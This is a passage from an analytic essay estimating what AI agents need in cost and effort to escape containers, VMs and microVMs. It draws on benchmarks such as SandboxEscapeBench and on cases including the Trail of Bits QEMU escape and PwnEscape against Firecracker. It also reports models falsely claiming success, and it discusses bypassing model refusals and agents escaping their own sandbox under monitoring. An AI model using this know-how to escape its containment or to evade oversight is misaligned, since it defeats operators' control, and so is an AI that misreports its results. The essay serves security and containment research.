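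The biggest omission is exploitation, since a crash was enough to score and no system had to turn one into an attack. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, had machines write exploits against each other, but on software made for the occasion. The 2025 targets also included no hypervisor, container engine or browser. The final therefore measures finding and confirming a flaw, on targets that are probably easier than a hypervisor, and with 2025 models that are now well behind the best. I expect today's models would find more for the same money, but the final provides no figure for writing an escape.

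### Flaws in isolation software

For isolation software, there are only accounts of individual discoveries, and none includes the cost. They do show how people and models divided the work.

*Escaping the Guest* (Tokarev, December 2025) describes a search of VirtualBox, Oracle's desktop hypervisor, by the security company Cyera. The team first ran a conventional scanner over VirtualBox's graphics code, which produced thousands of warnings, and asked Claude 4.1 Opus to pick out the real ones, but this turned up no critical flaw. They then wrote a stricter procedure, with definitions and worked examples, and had the model read the code directly.

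The model's first major lead was wrong. It had identified two operations that seemed able to interfere with each other, but had not read the code in another file that prevents this. The researchers tried and failed to trigger the supposed flaw, then gave the model the missing documentation. A later lead was correct, and they used it to crash the hypervisor. People chose the target, designed the procedure and tested the leads, while the model read the code and wrote much of the test program. Tokarev says the model took under 30 minutes to produce a first working version of that program, instead of three days. At that speed it would take much less time to confirm a flaw, but this is one company's estimate for one task.

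Tokarev also thought models could keep track of only two or three steps of an exploit that might need 15 to 30, but this was out of date within months.

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the program that runs a virtual machine on its host. They withheld the product's name because the flaw had no fix yet. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, which prevents most memory errors, but a monitor needs some code with that protection turned off. People supplied the test system and a short, general request, and the model did the searching. A malicious guest could easily use the flaw to crash the host, but the model could not produce a working exploit. Google's rewards for KVM suggest that turning a flaw into a working exploit may account for most of its value. However, the model did write an exploit for an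 unnamed web browser, combining four flaws to get through both layers of the browser's sandbox.

Three weeks later, a model did write a full escape from a virtual machine. *QEMU and UTM Escape* (Ryan A., 2026) describes how the security company Calif used Claude to attack QEMU and UTM. QEMU imitates a computer's hardware and is part of most Linux virtualisation, and UTM is a Mac application that includes a copy of QEMU. People picked the targets, noticed that UTM's copy was out of date, and told the model when its program crashed. They typed about a dozen short instructions. The model found the flaw, devised the attack, wrote about 1,500 lines of code, and adapted the code to Linux and UTM.

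The escape works only if QEMU's remote-display feature is on, which is usual on servers but not in UTM. A UTM user must also have chosen a slower, non-default mode, and an attacker on a Mac would still need another flaw to get past Apple's application sandbox.

It is also unclear whether Claude found the flaw independently. QEMU's developers had released a fix a week before Calif published, and Zero Day Initiative's *QEMU calc_image_hostmem Integer Overflow Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) traces the case back to 15 October 2025. Ryan A. cannot tell from the transcript whether Claude worked backwards from the public fix. The case is strong evidence that exploits have become cheaper to write, but much weaker evidence about the cost of finding a zero-day.

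Vghost, a flaw in the Linux kernel code that speeds up virtual machines' input and output, is a clearer case of discovery. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Vghost* credits the find to Corvus AI, the Chinese company's system of cooperating agents. The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026) reports that the flaw had been in the code for about nine years. It arose from two individually reasonable changes, made in 2017 and 2020, so the dangerous combination may be closer to six years old. MITRE's *CVE-2026-74580* (2026), the official record, rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10. The flaw mainly lets an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine. In one configuration, a guest can also take over the host program that runs it. Tencent released a fix on 3 August and published the details in October.

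Neither Tencent's summary nor The Hacker News explains what part people played in the work. The closest account is Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SCTPhantom* (2026), about an 18-year-old flaw that the same system, Corvus AI, found in Linux's networking code. That search began with a research plan listing the areas to examine, and Corvus AI broke the plan into small tasks: reading code, generating test traffic, sorting crashes and reproducing them.

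The system identified the flaw on 12 July. A reliable exploit that gave full control of the machine followed on 15 July, and an escape from a container on 27 July. In the container test, six of eight attempts gained full control of the host, and the other two failed without crashing it. The three days from identifying the flaw to a reliable exploit are well below the median of 22 in RAND's records, but it is unknown how many people worked on the exploit or for how long.

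### Duplicates, confirmation and diminishing returns

Running more copies of an automated attacker also produces more duplicate findings. In DARPA's final, the last-placed system, Lacrosse, generated over 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw, then ran out of computing resources and crashed. Software can remove most duplicates, but this takes some resources.

A team has less control over duplicates when someone else finds the flaw first. Oracle told Cyera that the Zero Day Initiative had already reported the VirtualBox flaw, and Calif's QEMU flaw had also been reported already. Both flaws were in simulated graphics hardware, which suggests that different searchers look in the same places. Two cases are too few to estimate a rediscovery rate and compare it with the 5.7% a year that Ablon found for secret flaws. But if attackers and defenders use similar models, the flaws that are easiest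 to find are also the ones someone else is most likely to find first.

How hard a flaw is to confirm depends on its kind. Many memory errors are easy to check, because a standard tool detects the bad access as it happens. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, all 112 were real. Judging how much a flaw matters takes more work. Carlini and colleagues had contractors review 198 reports by hand, and the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws by the time the results appeared.

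In a public report to QEMU's maintainers, Nasr asked how they would like to handle "another hundred or so" flaws that a language model had found and nobody had verified. Most were much less serious than the one he was reporting. If the hypothetical researcher spent a day checking each one, at about $800 a day, the checking would cost about $80,000, four times as much as the OpenBSD search. An attacker can skip the minor flaws, but first has to identify them.

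Returns also fall as a search goes on. If a team starts with the most promising files, p is highest at the start. If an early run has a 2% chance of finding a flaw and costs $20, the expected cost per flaw, c/p, is $1,000. Once the team is down to files with a 0.1% chance, it is $20,000, and at some point a flaw costs more than it is worth to the attacker. Carlini and colleagues published only totals for OpenBSD, so readers can't tell how quickly findings became rarer or what a second thousand runs would have added. The same money could pay for fewer, longer attempts, which may find flaws that a short run never would.

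## Long attempts and cheap retries against containers

Long attempts are hard to buy from people. Experts get tired, charge by the hour and tend to abandon a tedious approach before exhausting it, and a colleague who takes over a month later has to learn the work from scratch. An agent keeps going until it succeeds, breaks something or reaches its token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write in one attempt. An attacker who wants more persistence can usually raise that budget.

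METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, paid skilled professionals to do long software tasks to compare AI models with them. *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that some of them quit, some submitted wrong answers and others hit the eight-hour limit, even though METR offered bonuses for speed or success. The models had no time limit and a generous token budget, so they failed only by submitting wrong answers. Some people probably quit because they were stuck, so their quitting isn't quite evidence of boredom.

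METR's estimate of how long a task takes a person leaves out people who failed. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the length of task that models could complete, measured in human time, rose by 28–47%. The cost of an escape likewise includes failed attempts.

### Eighteen containers with known weaknesses

SandboxEscapeBench provides the most detailed measurements of persistence against an isolation boundary. It is a set of 18 container escape tasks that Marchand and colleagues built at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Eight involve configuration mistakes, such as giving a container privileges it doesn't need. The other ten involve published flaws from 2016 to 2024 in the Linux kernel or in the software that runs and manages containers.

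Each run put an agent inside a container with a command line and, in most tasks, administrator rights there. The agent had a network connection but no web search tool. Its task was to escape the container, but it wasn't told which weakness the researchers had left. The "host" was a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped was still in a sandbox. A run counted as a success only if the agent read a file on that host and submitted its exact contents.

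Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, with five runs per task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per run. The table gives the share of successful runs for the two best of these, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and for Claude Mythos Preview, which they tested later with a larger budget.

| Level | Tasks | Estimated time for an expert | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
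| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 41% | 41% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0% | 14% | 87% |

In discussing their first results, Marchand and colleagues report a 40% success rate at level 3 for the two best models and no success at levels 4 and 5, but their full results include two escapes by Opus 4.5 in five runs of one level 5 task. During development, they had seen Opus 4.5 solve that task through an easier flaw in the same outdated kernel, which may explain the discrepancy.

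Many runs cost about $1. The hypothetical researcher on $200,000 a year costs about $100 an hour, so a level 3 escape would cost $50 to $200 in human labour. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both escaped from the same three level 3 containers almost every time, at about $1 per escape, and never escaped from the other four. Dividing $1 by the 40% chance of success gives an average of $2.50 per escape, but that is too high for the first three containers, and no cost can yet be given for the other four.

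The human times in this comparison are also less certain than they look. A security expert estimated them, assuming a fairly direct route and access to reference material online, and nobody timed people on the tasks.

### Some models stop early

Some models stop using their tools before their budget runs out. GPT-5.2 did so in 92% of its failed runs, and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in 80%. Opus 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its runs, compared with about half for its predecessor, GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suspect a change in training but cannot confirm it.

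Safeguards probably explain part of that gap. In about 46% of GPT-5.2's runs, at least one message contained wording typical of a refusal, often a request for proof of authorisation. An attacker who removed or bypassed those safeguards might get more escapes from the same model, so its score is an unreliable measure of what it could do.

Persistence helps little if a model lacks the necessary skill. Haiku 4.5 used its whole budget whenever it failed, yet it escaped in only 18% of its runs and never above level 2.

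DeepSeek-R1, another open-weight model, persisted less usefully, submitting an average of 21 wrong answers per run. 87% of its failed runs included a false claim of success. These errors would not hinder an attacker much here, because the attacker can easily verify an escape by checking whether the file's contents are correct.

### What a larger budget buys

Across all the tasks, success rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget. If *T* is the budget and *a* and *b* are constants, then:

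**success rate ≈ a + b × log₁₀(T)**

Each tenfold increase in the token budget adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of runs with 100,000 tokens, 30% with a million and 40% with ten million. The first ten-point gain takes 900,000 more tokens per run, and the second takes nine million more. Larger budgets keep raising the success rate, but each additional point takes more tokens than the last. This pattern must break down before the success rate reaches 100%.

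This smooth curve is an average over very different tasks. An individual task may have a token threshold below which a model always fails and above which it nearly always succeeds. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn that a failure at 100,000 tokens doesn't rule out an escape with more tokens.

Whether one long attempt or several short ones will work better depends on the task. In one level 3 task, the successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that the task requires a minimum amount of work and that any attempt that stops short of it will fail. In one level 2 task, most successful runs took fewer than 25 messages, but more than a tenth of those by GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 took over 100. Because the lengths varied so widely, an attacker would probably do better with many short attempts at that task.

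Marchand and colleagues also told the models in advance what the weakness was, to measure how much of the work was finding it. This helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a great deal when token budgets were small. Above about 100,000 tokens, it still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but barely changed GPT-5's. An attacker who uses an n-day already has this help, so for some models, scores measured without it understate the threat to a machine that is missing a known update.

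### Once in five tries, or every time

An attacker who can retry, such as a cloud customer who can rent a new container after every failure, needs a model to succeed only once, while an attacker who loses access after one failure needs it to succeed on the first attempt. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, an attacker with five attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 40% for an attacker with only one.

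Soon after publishing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with a budget of 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, escaped from each of the 18 containers at least once. The counts below come from their full results. Errors cut some runs short, so a few tasks have fewer than five runs.

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
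|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 9 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Opus 4.5 | 52% | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 15 | 8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 66% | 14 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 68% | 14 | 11 |
| Mythos Preview | 84% | 18 | 12 |

Retries barely helped GPT-5. If it had had the same 49% chance on every task, it would have solved about 97% of them at least once in five tries. It solved half, because it succeeded every time on eight tasks, failed every time on nine and had mixed results on one. This is an almost complete case of the problem with copies of one model that the last section described in theory.

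The same pattern appears in tasks other than escapes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A retry would be worthwhile only on the tasks with mixed results.

Retries help the newer models much more. GPT-5.5 escaped in some runs but not others on seven tasks, and Mythos Preview did so on six, so a second or third attempt often turned a failure into an escape. GPT-5.5 succeeded in a smaller share of its runs than GPT-5.4 Pro, but the number of tasks it solved at least once was higher by one. That difference could easily be chance, but it illustrates how the better model for an attacker with one attempt may not be the better one for an attacker with many.

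Five runs are also too few to prove that a model can't do a task. Marchand and colleagues calculate that five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%, so a model might solve some of the tasks it failed if it had more attempts.

The comparison between older and newer models also overstates how much the models alone improved, because the newer ones had more tokens as well as more skill. The larger budget also costs more. If a run that used all 2.5 million tokens cost $1, one that used all 100 million would cost $40 at the same prices, which is still less than the cost of half an hour of the hypothetical researcher's time.

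### Crashes

In the longer runs, models sometimes crashed the sandbox they were trying to escape, which ended the attempt. Marchand and colleagues hadn't seen this in the first tests. The sandbox became unresponsive in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, 20 of Opus 4.6's 31, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. Of the 75 crashes the researchers classified, 18 brought down the host virtual machine, and the rest broke the container or the software that managed it.

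Most crashes came early. Half of Mythos Preview's crashes happened in the first 16% of the run, and half of the two GPT models' crashes happened in the first 5%. Mythos Preview failed only by breaking something, never by running out of its 100 million tokens, and it usually had most of them left when it failed.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in a real deployment it would attract attention and end the agent's access. Repeated attempts therefore carry a risk of detection that the token cost doesn't include. At level 4, Mythos Preview's ten runs produced three escapes and seven crashes. The tokens for ten runs may be cheap, but on a live system each of the seven crashes would have given the operator a chance to notice that something was wrong.

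How much this noise matters depends on where the attacker makes it. A team attacking somebody else's servers can let its agents crash a private copy of the target until they have a working exploit, and only then use it on the real servers. Finished exploits can be fairly quiet. Even the failed runs of Tencent's container escape did not crash the host. An agent trying to escape its own sandbox usually has no private copy, so it has to experiment on the real boundary, where anyone monitoring it can see the attempts.

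Marchand and colleagues used no monitoring in the benchmark and did not require stealth, so the agents had nothing to gain by being careful. A quieter approach might have caused fewer crashes or led to fewer escapes, but the benchmark did not test this. Its scores are therefore not estimates of how often an attack would succeed against a defended system.

Crashes also make it hard to tell whether larger budgets have stopped helping. On the harder tasks, the newer models' success levelled off instead of continuing to rise with the logarithm of the budget. Marchand and colleagues attribute the levelling off largely to crashes and call the result inconclusive.

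### Hard for people, hard for models

The specialists who rated these tasks agreed fairly well about what is hard for a specialist, but the results suggest that their ratings are a weaker guide to what is hard for models. All four newer models did better at level 5 than at level 4, where only Mythos Preview escaped.

Level 4 had only two tasks, so this could be chance. A second expert rated both tasks one level easier, so the first may have misjudged their difficulty. All seven of Mythos Preview's failures at that level were crashes, so the low score may partly reflect how easily those two test systems crashed.

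Better evidence of a mismatch comes from outside security. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares the time people need for 228 tasks, mostly software ones, with how hard 26 AI systems found them. The difficulty for AI hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose with the logarithm of human time. It therefore rose much less from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

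In the first container results, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 solved every task that experts had estimated at under half an hour, but only about 40% of those at the next level. Work factor measured in expert hours can therefore mislead defenders about short escapes, because a boundary that takes an expert 25 minutes to cross may be barely safer against an agent than one that takes five.

### How long a task agents can now finish

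The hardest task in SandboxEscapeBench would take an expert an estimated one to two hours, and the best models can now complete much longer tasks. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent has a predicted 50% chance of completing. To calculate it, METR fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

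*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year.

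According to METR, this figure measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, METR says, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person a week in a day or so. The horizon is still relevant to persistence, because a task that long usually has many steps that depend on earlier ones, and an agent that loses track of its work will fail.

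METR also doesn't count work as one long task if it can be split up. It treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and does the same for searching a huge haystack for needles. By this definition, the wide searches for flaws in OpenBSD were many short tasks. Building an exploit is closer to METR's example of a long task, repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

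The exact number of hours is uncertain because human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, according to Faisal. ErnestScribbler calculates that a plausible systematic error in METR's human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If a working week is 40 hours, an error that large would put the true figure anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

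In the records that Ablon studied, the median exploit took 22 days, or roughly 120 working hours at the salary used earlier. That is about three times as long as the week-long tasks that models can now manage. But METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, with some machine learning and security work, and models have already written some exploits in days, so the horizon isn't a cut-off for what they can do.

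METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and agents do worse on messier tasks. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam analyzed internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam found that the 80% success horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google DeepMind, while estimates based on METR's chart were 33 to 41 times higher. In METR's tests of judgment, no model designed an evaluation good enough for METR to use.

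An escape is an unusual mix of work that is easy to check and work that depends on judgment. The result is as easy to check as anything in METR's suite, so an agent can try things and learn at once whether they worked. But choosing which part of a large hypervisor to study for a month takes judgment, and nothing confirms the choice until a flaw turns up. SandboxEscapeBench requires almost none of that judgment, because all 18 of its weaknesses were already known, and a tightly configured, fully updated container would have none of them.

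Some of its other simplifications held the models back. Marchand and colleagues used a basic agent without web search or lasting memory, and they expect better designs to score higher. The agents also looked for any way out, and during development they found four routes that the researchers had not intended. Two of these used default login details that the researchers had left in place. An operator who has closed every known flaw may still have left something similar open.

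The retest, from spring 2026, appears to be the latest detailed result for containers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and put six in a category for escapes and related tests, though some of these measure something else, such as whether an agent will agree to run risky code. Rashidi also found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never against each other on a shared benchmark, so a dollar figure for an ordinary container can't be scaled up to gVisor or a microVM. Marchand and colleagues excluded hypervisor escapes. The evidence on those comes from separate tests, including 12-hour sessions against a virtual machine.

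## Tests and contests against virtual machines

Most public evidence on hypervisors comes from one-off demonstrations. These can prove that an escape is possible and show roughly how long one takes, but they can't provide a success rate like those for the 18 containers.

The most detailed account is Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, the post behind Schneier's warning about off-the-shelf virtual machines. In August 2026 the firm had early access to GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. A researcher at Trail of Bits, identified by CyberInsider as Dinaburg, told the model to break out of a virtual machine and counted three escapes.

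### Three rounds against an ordinary virtual machine

The target was the kind of VM that Dinaburg normally used to contain agents, on a Linux computer with an AMD processor. KVM ran the guest's instructions from inside the host's kernel. QEMU imitated the guest's devices, and a small library called libslirp connected the guest to the network. The guest depended on all three, so a flaw in any of them might let it escape.

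Dinaburg told the agent that it was playing a hacking game and would win by reading a particular file on the host. It was free to do anything inside the VM. The test therefore measured what the model could do when asked, and doesn't show whether a model would try to escape unprompted. After each round Dinaburg updated more of the host's software.

| Round | Software on the host | What the agent used | Result |
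|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As Dinaburg normally ran it | Januscape, a KVM flaw made public a few weeks earlier | The host froze after about an hour |
| 2 | The newest kernel that Debian 12 offered | Two known flaws that Debian's copy of libslirp still had | Escape |
| 3 | The same, plus the newest QEMU and libslirp, with QEMU cut down to the features needed | Three zero-days, and one KVM flaw that Linux's developers had fixed but Debian 12 had not | Escape |

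The Januscape flaw had been in the Linux kernel for 16 years, according to University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*. Kim (2026) described it publicly in *Januscape* on 6 July. Two days later, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported that Google had paid $250,000 for it, the full reward for an escape in its standing programme. The agent could read about the flaw but had no public exploit to copy, so it wrote its own, which froze the whole computer when the agent tried it.

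Dinaburg is certain that a few revisions would have made this exploit work. That is plausible, but the kernel update ended the round before the agent could revise it. Marchand and colleagues counted a crash as a failure, and by that rule the agent escaped in two of three rounds.

The agent's hour also isn't comparable to Google's $250,000, which was for a previously unreported flaw and a working exploit. The agent started from a description of the flaw, and its exploit didn't quite work.

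In the second round, the agent escaped through libslirp. Dinaburg had not known what libslirp was, let alone that this version had known flaws. The specialist knowledge needed for the escape came from the model. This casts doubt on the old assumption that experts are few, because a human attacker can hardly attack a component they have never heard of. Dinaburg is a professional, though, and someone with no background in security might have set the test up badly or misread its results.

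The third round needed the most persistence. The agent worked in stretches of about 12 hours, gave parts of the job to many subordinate agents, and condensed its notes whenever they grew too long for the model to take in at once. It first tried a known flaw in a printing service on the host, but a Linux security tool blocked that route to the file. Then it tried flaws in the processor, which gave unreliable results. After that it read the source code of the kernel, QEMU and their libraries, and combined four flaws into a reliable escape. It left four others out of the escape, including the one in the printing service.

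A human team pays salaries for failed attempts like these. Dinaburg had only a small part in them: "My main job was to physically reboot the machine" when the agent froze it.

### How representative the test was

The host was an easier target than a well-maintained server. It ran Debian 12, which was no longer the current release, and Dinaburg had switched off Linux's protections against processor flaws. The old release mattered in every round, but the missing protections probably made little difference, since the agent tried to exploit those flaws and gave up.

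Outdated software mattered even in the third test, where the machine was not fully updated. QEMU and libslirp were new by then, but the kernel was still Debian's, and one of the four flaws in the chain no longer existed in the newest Linux. On a host with the newest kernel, the agent would have needed a replacement for that flaw. It might have found one, given how many other flaws it found, but nobody tested this.

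Dinaburg also started the agent outside the VM and let it log in, so that a crash inside the VM would not interrupt its work. Dinaburg acknowledges in the post that this could have allowed cheating, and relies on being able to audit the final exploit. The setup is fairly realistic for a criminal attacking a cloud provider, who would also practise on a private copy. But it makes the task easier than it would be for an agent trying to leave its own sandbox. Such an agent might find it harder to learn what the host was running, could lose its notes whenever the VM went down, and would have no helper to restart the machine.

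There was only one machine, and each round ended at the first result. One success in one try is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5% at the 95% confidence level. The same pattern in three different rounds makes a rate that low hard to believe, but it doesn't show whether the agent would succeed nine times in ten or one time in three.

The post doesn't give a cost either, but it is possible to make a rough comparison. At the hypothetical researcher's salary, a typical exploit in RAND's records took about $12,000 of labour to write, not counting the search for the flaw. If one 12-hour session did all the work of the third round, including the search, its computing would have had to cost $1,000 an hour to match the human labour on the exploit alone. At the prices in the container benchmark, $12,000 buys about 30 billion tokens. GPT 5.6-Cyber may cost several times more per token,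 and running many subordinate agents at once can be expensive, but the session was probably still cheaper than the people it replaced, though by an unknown amount.

### The same agent against Firecracker

Dinaburg then had the agent attack Firecracker, Amazon's stripped-down microVM. The agent froze the machine by exploiting more Linux kernel flaws, all of which Linux's developers had already fixed, but it did not escape. Dinaburg thinks more time might have changed the outcome, but still calls Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target".

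Direct comparisons between boundaries are rare, so even this small one is useful. The same model, directed by the same person, escaped QEMU but failed to escape Firecracker. However, the post doesn't give the length of the Firecracker attempt, and a single failure is weak evidence that a boundary is strong. The crash also shows that the guest could reach enough of the host's kernel to bring it down, even though Firecracker has far less code than QEMU.

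*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) supports the general ranking with different evidence. It compares five sandbox products for AI-written code on six measures, including how much of the host the guest can reach, how fast fixes arrive and how many flaws have been published. MicroVMs, user-space kernels and containers differed clearly on every architectural measure, but products of the same type did not. None of these measures captures the time or money an escape takes, so the study's ranking of boundaries by exposure can't be converted into a work factor.

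Vercel, whose sandboxes run on Firecracker, got a similar result. Its chief technology officer had an open-weight model with no safeguards attack the company's own product. The model mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, but it did not escape. The model and budget are undisclosed, so the result is little guide to how a stronger model or a longer attempt would fare. It does show that an agent can do, unaided, some of the tedious preparatory work that was once assumed to deter attackers, such as building a test machine.

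### Two weeks and a million dollars

Vercel then held a public contest from 18 August to 1 September 2026, offering up to $1 million in total to researchers who could break out of its live sandboxes. The Stack quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as looking forward to showing what the leading models can and cannot do against real safeguards.

Vercel offered $25,000 to $50,000 for a critical flaw, reserving the top payment for reading or changing another customer's data. It offered $10,000 to $25,000 for a high-severity flaw, $5,000 to $10,000 for a medium one and $1,000 to $5,000 for a low one. It paid once for each underlying flaw, so twenty separate findings at the top rate would have used up the fund.

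Vercel required researchers to demonstrate their attack on a running sandbox and would not pay for a flaw inferred only from reading code. This rule should remove most of the plausible but wrong reports that had led other companies to close their bounty programmes, because an automated searcher can write a convincing report far more easily than it can break a live service.

The challenge covered two boundaries, the microVM and a firewall on the host that limits where a sandbox may send data. A program that gets past the firewall can leak secrets without leaving the VM. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security company AIR published a flaw in that firewall in October.

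The two-week challenge was short by older standards. RAND's median time to write an exploit was 22 days, even after the flaw had been found. Two of the hypothetical researchers would cost their employer about $15,400 over the two weeks, so they would need roughly a 31% chance of winning the top payment to break even. A team working by hand, with no flaw to start from, could hardly have expected such good odds against a hardened microVM. The terms favored people who already had an unpublished flaw or could search for one quickly.

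### PwnEscape, on live machines and in the laboratory

Paulos Yibelo reports in *PwnEscape* that Vercel's final tally contained one critical finding. His own team at pwn.ai, a company that sells security tests, had submitted it. The team says it found the basis of the attack within three days.

PwnEscape is a flaw in the host's Linux kernel, in the code that handles network traffic. A guest's traffic passes through that kernel even under Firecracker. Yibelo's team had deliberately looked beyond the hypervisor, and it found no mistake in how Vercel had configured its sandbox. The 1975 rule about minimising shared mechanisms explains the result well. Vercel had greatly reduced the shared code, and the team got in through some of what remained.

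Reports of the case often run together results from two different places. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) keeps them apart:

- On Vercel's live service, the team read the host's memory from inside a sandbox. Each network packet brought back about 32 bytes, and the guest could go on sending packets indefinitely. At that rate, a gigabyte takes about 34 million packets. According to Vercel, none of the entrants demonstrated access to its customers' own data.
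- On machines of its own, configured to match Vercel's, the team crashed the host and every sandbox on it. It also took full administrator control of a host from inside a guest.

Yibelo told The Hacker News that the second result was "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment." That limit is partly a matter of research ethics. Trying the same thing on Vercel's servers would have risked crashing customers' sandboxes, so a responsible researcher would stop at reading memory even with a complete exploit. The laboratory result on a close copy is good evidence that the live service was open to a full escape, but it isn't proof, because a copy lacks the real service's other traffic and the staff who monitor it.

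The three days cover only the first discovery, which at first looked like a small leak of memory. According to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), Rauch confirmed the zero-day on 3 October, and by 5 October Yibelo was describing a full escape to administrator control of the host. So the full escape took between three days and seven weeks from the announcement of the challenge. If it took most of the seven weeks, the team wrote the exploit no faster than RAND's group had.

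People played a much larger part than in the Trail of Bits test. The team used its own system for running long investigations, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol doing most of the reasoning. The system recorded hypotheses and failed experiments and could pursue several lines of investigation at once. The model read source code, explored possible attacks and challenged assumptions. People chose the questions, directed the work, disputed the model's findings and checked the interesting ones on real machines. The team had already studied KVM for Google's reward programme, and the three-day figure does not count that earlier work. A company that sells automated testing has an incentive to exaggerate its software's role, so its statement that humans led the research is more credible than the opposite claim would have been.

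Firerun cites another outlet's report that the payment was $50,000, which would cover about 13 weeks of the hypothetical researcher's time. One person with a subscription to a good model would have made a good profit, but a team of four working all seven weeks would have lost money even before paying for computing. Google would probably have paid nothing for the same flaw, despite offering a top reward five times as large, because its programme didn't cover the networking code beside KVM where the flaw was found.

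In a second post, *Firecracker VM Escape*, Yibelo reports using PwnEscape to escape a Firecracker microVM and run code on the host as its administrator. This qualifies Trail of Bits' finding that Firecracker withstood an agent working largely alone in August, because a team of specialists with a comparable model found a way through the kernel beneath it that autumn.

### The AMD flaw in November

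On 18 November the security firm Terra Security published another escape from KVM, CVE-2026-99312. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had rented an ordinary virtual machine from the cloud provider DigitalOcean and read about 127 GB of the host's memory from inside it. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) notes that on a shared server this can include the memory of other customers' virtual machines. DigitalOcean confirmed that the exploit worked on its hosts.

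Here too, the more dangerous half of the demonstration took place in private. Yomtov read memory on DigitalOcean's machine but changed it only on one of Terra's own servers, where the guest wrote 32 attacker-chosen bytes into the host's kernel.

The flaw affects only hosts with AMD processors that allow nested virtualisation, which lets a virtual machine run others inside itself. Many providers that Terra surveyed had not switched nested virtualisation on. As a result, severity ratings vary. Linux's own team gave the flaw 8.8 out of 10, Red Hat gave it a preliminary 5.6, and DigitalOcean treated it as critical. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) argues that the low scores reflect how many machines are exposed, not how bad the flaw is on exposed machines. None of these ratings measures how hard the flaw was to find.

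The Hacker News credits the discovery to Yomtov. The case can't count as a result for automated attackers without evidence that a model took part, and it gives no search time or cost to compare with the others. It is still relevant to the supply of flaws, because Linux's developers introduced this one in 2022 while fixing a different security problem. It then went unnoticed for just under four years in some of the most closely studied code in cloud computing.

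A smaller case from July shows why the human role needs checking before a result is counted as an AI escape. Damore's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork got out of a Linux virtual machine on a Mac. But the article's text credits researchers at the company Accomplish AI with exploiting the flaw so that the agent could break out. Linux's developers had already fixed the flaw in mid-June. The case shows that this product's boundary was weak, but not what an agent can do by itself.

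### The cases side by side

| Target | Attacker | Human role | Time | Known cost or price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU and KVM on Debian 12, round 1 | GPT 5.6-Cyber | Set the task, restarted the host | About an hour | Unknown | Host crash |
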